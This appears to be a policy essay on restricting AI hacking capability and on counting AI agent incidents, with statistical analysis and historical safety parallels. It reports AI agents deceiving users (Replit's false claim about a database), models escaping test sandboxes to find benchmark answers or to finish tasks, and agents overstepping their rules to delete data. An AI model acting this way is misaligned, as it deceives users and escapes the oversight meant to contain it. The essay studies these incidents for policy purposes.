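Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling. The card let outsiders read the company's reasons for withholding the model, but they could not check those reasons by using the model themselves.

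Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. By September, access to its models was roughly tiered. Anyone could use a public model such as Claude Fable 5.1, which has misuse filters, but Mythos 5.1 had no public sign-up. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing customers, security professionals who passed its Cyber Verification Program, and life-science researchers through a scheme it ran with the US government. All of them had to belong to US organisations.

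A misuse filter is software that blocks requests and answers that look like help with an attack. It relies mainly on the text, so it may block a defender who types exactly what an attacker would while looking for a flaw to repair. Verification instead checks who is applying for access, so an approved defender can ask questions that a filter would block for everyone else. The risk moves to the approved organisation, because a criminal who steals its credentials gets its access too.

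The US government also used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had released a later version, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners and then made it unavailable, apparently because of these controls. The company announced in a notice listed on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that the controls had ended and that it had restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. American customers may have lost access as well because export law can count a foreign employee inside the country as a foreign recipient. Anthropic had set its original limit voluntarily and could have dropped it at any time, but it had to obey the export controls.

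Limits like these delay the spread of hacking ability until downloadable models catch up. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute estimated this lag using tests of hacking ability. Leading downloadable models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap held for Mythos Preview, downloadable models would have caught up with it between August and early November 2026.

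The lead was probably longer on the hardest tasks. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Forty-one of the tasks involved V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing in any of them, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

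### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing training data

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot enforce filters or verification, since anyone can run a downloaded copy without them. It can still change what the model learns before release. The Beijing company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, publishing the weights in early November. It removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training text and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well (InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026)).

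Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so it could measure the difference. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of its in-house test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
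| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, and the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can follow how a complicated program works can often find where it will break. Moonshot wanted to keep that skill, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

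Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would raise the limit of what open models could do in hacking. By its own figures it succeeded, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the uncut one would have scored above it. But this standard sets no fixed maximum score. Each time one company publishes a stronger open model, every other company can match it and still meet the standard.

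The restriction is also not permanent, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further and put back some of what Moonshot left out. This would take expensive hardware, since the model has nearly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If Moonshot turns out to have left out too little, it cannot recall the copies, whereas Anthropic can close an account or tighten a filter the same day.

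Even so, the exercise was worthwhile because it gave regulators a rare estimate of how much one developer reduced a model's hacking ability by removing data. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing this ability unusually frank for a product launch. Moonshot's results suggest that the method can make a downloadable model somewhat worse at hacking, but a rule requiring developers to remove the ability altogether would probably also make the model much worse at programming.

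### When a restriction becomes a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's reporting law. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

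The bill's most important provision for today's agents is its list of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is hacking, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

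Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who wrote in September that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill lists both traits. Its ban on deception might cover even more AI. Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that nobody could recover his database, and a prosecutor could call that deceiving a human unless the law required some kind of intent.

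The word "possess" makes the list even stricter. A programmer who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro to a work computer could possess a banned system. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

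Casar replied to critics that the bill would not pause all AI, and that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. The second point is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't justify the bill's list of six traits. The sponsors could better defend the list as deliberately broad, since a legislature that waits for a system with all six traits may act too late. But in that case they are proposing to withdraw most leading models from use, and they should argue for that openly.

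Some people who share the sponsors' worries think they went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but opposes the permanent ban (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

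The summary also includes a milder, capability-specific restriction. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands, and a developer could keep its model once the capability was removed. Moonshot's results show why the two parts of the bill conflict. A developer can reduce a model's hacking ability but probably can't eliminate it, and if any remaining ability counts as a precursor trait, the duty to remove it becomes a ban on the model. To avoid this, Congress would have to name a test and set a maximum score.

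In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

### Incidents, weaknesses and measured ability

The limits on OpenClaw came after publicity about its weaknesses and, in China, an unusual rush to install it. The Korean bans came a week after the official publication of the critical flaw. No single harmful event seems to have prompted either country's measures.

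Project Glasswing is the clearest case of a measure based on a model's tested abilities before any known harm. Anthropic withheld the model because it was concerned about what the test results implied. Moonshot's cuts also followed a measurement, but Kimi K3 had escaped from a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the resulting scrutiny may have influenced the company. China had also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the release.

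The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines the two kinds of trigger. The attack on Hugging Face caused modest losses but helped to prompt the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders referred to the attack when he announced the bill on 3 September. The bill's prohibitions, however, depend on what a system can do, so they would apply even to models that have hurt no one.

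Acting on measured ability let Anthropic give software companies a head start before anyone misused Mythos Preview. But the developers measured their own models and also decided what result was too high. Anthropic kept its model from the public, while Moonshot published the weights of a model that solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test. The companies used different tests, so nobody can tell from the scores which model was more dangerous. A government could at least compare the models if somebody other than the developers ran an agreed test.

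### Defenders need the same tools

The main objection to all these restrictions is that defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, whether to repair or exploit them. Limiting models' ability to find flaws therefore hinders defenders too, and they are more likely than attackers to obey the limits. Hugging Face met this problem when commercial models' filters blocked its analysis of the July breach. Moonshot uses the same argument to defend publishing weights, which it says lets more organisations check their own software.

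The objection is strong against filters that treat everyone alike, and stronger against the precursor list, which could make it a crime for a security team to possess the tool it needs. It is weaker against giving defenders a head start, because an attacker needs only one working flaw, while a software company has to find the flaw, write a fix and wait for customers to install it. If everyone had received Mythos Preview on the same day, attackers would probably have gained more at first. That advantage shrinks as companies fix the flaws and open models catch up, so the case for restricting a particular model weakens over time.

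Some defenders also get no head start. As of September, a hospital in Seoul or a government agency in Canberra could not get Mythos 5.1, although both run software with the kinds of flaws it finds. They had to wait for American suppliers to fix the software, or use an open model that may be months behind. Verification could also be too slow in an emergency, so it would help if organisations could apply for verified access before an attack.

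## How much a small incident can show

By October 2026, published counts of incidents involving AI agents ranged from 30 to tens of thousands. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, took the lower figure from the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. Mills (2026), in *Scoop* for the news site Axios, got the higher figure from unnamed sources. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 entries, and *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) has 244. These figures are compatible because they are counts of different things over different periods.

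### Why the counts differ

| Source | Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna database, cited by Mawson | 30 | Since 2022 | Deletions, break-ins, financial transactions, interference with shutdown controls |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | 44 | Collected for a review in February and March 2026, then updated | Steps that an agent took clearly against its user's intention |
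| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | 244 | First reported January 2025 to October 2026 | Incidents found through web searches and then verified |
| Mills | Tens of thousands | "Recent months" before late September 2026 | Problematic steps in tests and real use, including failed attempts |

METR's count depends heavily on what companies publish. Anthropic's model cards supplied 21 of the 44 entries. Another 18 came from METR's own tests. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in those tests and included only the most interesting.

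AI agents searched the web and found 253 candidates. The researchers excluded seven that they could not confirm and two that conflicted with their sources, which left 244. One of those two was the deletion of the Swedish television series. An AI agent was blamed in a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that the cause was human error.

The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) treats a whole campaign as one record, however many victims it has. When OpenAI's agents leaked ChatGPT users' pictures, Mills wrote of 53 images and Mawson of 53 cases, but a registry might record a single event. The *Agent Incident Registry* also separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations, which can otherwise make a list look more alarming than it is.

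Mills's figure is the least useful as a measure of harm. Her sources said that most of the incidents were not known to have hurt anyone, and some came from tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. She notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests where it had no other way to solve the task. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts without affecting any outsider. The title of Marcus (2026), *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, uses "toll", a word that usually refers to victims. But Marcus also asked a fair question about the incidents not covered by "most", and Mills's sources gave no number for those.

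Public databases have the opposite weakness. Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI, reach at least 1,697. MIT notes that the database relies on submissions and, using automated classification, places only 2% of its incidents before a system's release. Test escapes will rarely appear there unless a company discloses them. Public reports also tend to leave out an agent's logs and reasoning, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out, so the cause of even a well-known case may be uncertain.

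### How many agents are in use

As with robotaxi crashes, turning these counts into rates requires a measure of use, and no public source seems to give a reliable total of agents. The nearest substitute is a count of tools published by the UK AI Security Institute. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) identified 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A tool here is a single function, such as sending an email. The count doesn't show how many agents there are, because one agent may use dozens of tools and thousands of agents may share the same tool.

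Stein found download figures for about a fifth of the servers, totaling 78 million downloads. A download only shows that somebody installed the software, not how often an agent used it. The figures also miss tools that run remotely and copies that companies store themselves.

Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let AI agents change something, such as by editing a file or making a payment, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use, as estimated from downloads. Incidents could therefore become more common even if each action became safer, much as drone reports rose with drone sales in 2015. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, which may help explain why so many of the early harms were deleted databases.

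More people outside software have started using agents since then. Matias and Zhang report that Meta's Muse passed four million users soon after its release in September 2026. That figure counts people, and some of them may run several agents while others may have stopped using any after the first day.

### A worked example: three incidents in 141,000 runs

Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests is unusual because it gives both a number of incidents and a number of runs. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000. Three is a small number, and chance could easily have made it one or five. The Poisson distribution allows for this. It gives the probability of seeing *k* events when the expected number is *λ*:

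```
P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!
```

With three incidents observed, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.62 to 8.77. At the lower limit, three or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, three or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing 141,006 runs by each limit gives a rate of between roughly one incident in 230,000 runs and one in 16,000.

For ten million similar runs, the central estimate implies about 213 incidents, with an interval of about 44 to 620. That range is already wide, but it accounts only for chance. It assumes that the runs are independent and the rate stays the same, and neither assumption is safe here.

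All three incidents shared a cause, the open internet connection. Closing it might bring the rate close to zero, and leaving it open in all ten million runs might produce far more than 620 incidents. The six runs involved were also not independent, since four of them attacked the same company because its name matched the fictional target's. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to 1 in 23,500.

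The choice of denominator matters even more. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found four incidents of this severity. That is a rate of 1 in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first estimate. At this rate, ten million runs would probably produce no incidents. Both figures are correct, so a critic could accurately quote the first and a company the second.

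The rate can't be applied to ten million short customer requests, because each of the original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, with the usual safeguards switched off. The incidents also involved four different models, and newer ones acted harmfully less often in Anthropic's replica of one incident.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose that Anthropic closed the connection and then completed another 141,006 runs without an incident. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were that high, a clean record would occur only about 5% of the time.

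Here the limit would be 3 in 141,006, or 1 in 47,000, the same rate that Anthropic observed before the repair, so the clean record would only just rule out the old rate. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox would take seconds and give much better evidence that the repair had worked. But that check covers only one known cause, while a long clean record is also some evidence about unknown causes.

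Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

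For injuries reported to the police, which are much more common, the distance falls to 3.9 million miles. Regulators have good reason to watch small harms, since these produce usable figures years earlier, but it is difficult to decide what those figures imply about deaths.

### Why frequent small harms may not predict rare large ones

Safety managers have long assumed that the numbers of small and large accidents rise and fall together. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured no one. Many companies concluded that reducing small accidents would also reduce large ones.

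Small incidents can indicate the risk of large ones only when both have the same causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker later found that BP had taken low rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. But rates of slips and falls indicated very little about the risk of overfilling a tower with flammable liquid. *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) found that US carriers with more non-fatal incidents did not have higher passenger death rates.

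The deletion at PocketOS could happen only because an agent ignored its rules, a token had too much power and an API required no confirmation. A catastrophe involving agents would probably require different failures, such as an agent that could keep running while people tried to stop it. METR's list is somewhat reassuring here. Of its 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, but no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

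However, an agent that successfully hid its actions would not be on the list. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to report or never noticed. A long list of minor cases is therefore weak evidence both for and against a risk of serious harm.

A more useful question is how many safeguards failed in an incident and how many were left. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for faults at power stations by estimating the probability that each one would have led to reactor damage. Regulators of AI agents could ask the same question, but they could not yet calculate the probability in the same way, because nobody has a comparably reliable model of how an agent could cause a disaster.

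### The case for acting on small incidents

A single incident can't show how often a failure happens, but it can prove that the failure is possible and reveal how it comes about. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, and Anthropic added one after the incidents. Researchers can also learn from other people's failures. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilt 96 of its incidents so that researchers could study them again.

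Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. It began after a TWA airliner approaching Washington in December 1974 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. It removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, and it waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days and meets other conditions. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is, since people choose whether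 to file them.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that US airlines between 1990 and 2007 became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that seemed harmless. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they let testing continue after an alert about the channel the company's agents later used in the Hugging Face breach. Somebody therefore has to examine reports of incidents that seem harmless, as well as collect them.

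Another argument for acting early comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol is a good example. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and sales stopped for a time. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and American drivers could still buy leaded petrol 70 years later.

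Agents may become entrenched much faster. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026, so agents already help build the tools that other agents use. But leaded petrol is a case chosen with hindsight, and early alarms that proved false are easier to forget. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse if they prove wrong. This remedy favours a delay on deletions over a ban, and it applies to the rules as much as to the technology.

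There is also good evidence that modest enforcement can work. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with similar workplaces that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. However, accidents did not prompt these inspections, so the study supports routine checks more than reacting to incidents.

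### The case against

Governments don't respond to incidents in proportion to their number or cost. *After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such events can push an issue up the agenda, particularly when an organised group already has a proposal. Hundreds of agents breaking into a well-known AI company is much closer to a focusing event than a car rental firm losing its bookings, although the second kind of failure may affect more businesses.

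A vivid event can still lead to a good rule. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress ended more than a decade of deadlock and required new tankers to have double hulls. *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) estimated that double hulls reduced the average spill by 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in barge accidents.

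Airport security after the attacks of September 2001 is a less encouraging example. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel*, found that baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%. They estimated that more than 100 additional people died on the roads in three months because travellers drove instead. The study did not measure how many attacks the screening prevented, so it can't show that screening was a mistake. But it shows that a safety rule can move people towards another danger, as a rule on AI agents could if it drove businesses from monitored agents to unmonitored ones.

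Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required somebody to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the requirement also held back light motor cars until 1896. A rule written for the agents of 2026 could become outdated much faster. An expiry date helps because it forces a review. NHTSA's crash reporting order has one, and the agency has loosened the order twice since 2021 without abandoning it.

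The most practical objection is that penalties discourage disclosure. The clearest evidence comes from Danish air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark promised controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most mistakes they reported. According to Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Flying had not become that much more dangerous, so a jump in reports after a new law may be a sign that the law is working.

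Removing all penalties would go too far, as Cruise's incomplete crash reports suggest. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examines an American programme that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own breaches of environmental law. Companies were more likely to report if they had immunity for what they disclosed, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Protection and enforcement together seem to encourage reporting, which supports Australia's plan to explore protections for developers who report, provided that concealment remains punishable.

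Neither helps if developers never look for incidents, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few could afford a search on Anthropic's scale. A law could require smaller, regular checks instead. It should also matter who receives the reports. New York's new agency will both monitor incidents and enforce the law, and American pilots distrusted a much similar arrangement in 1975.
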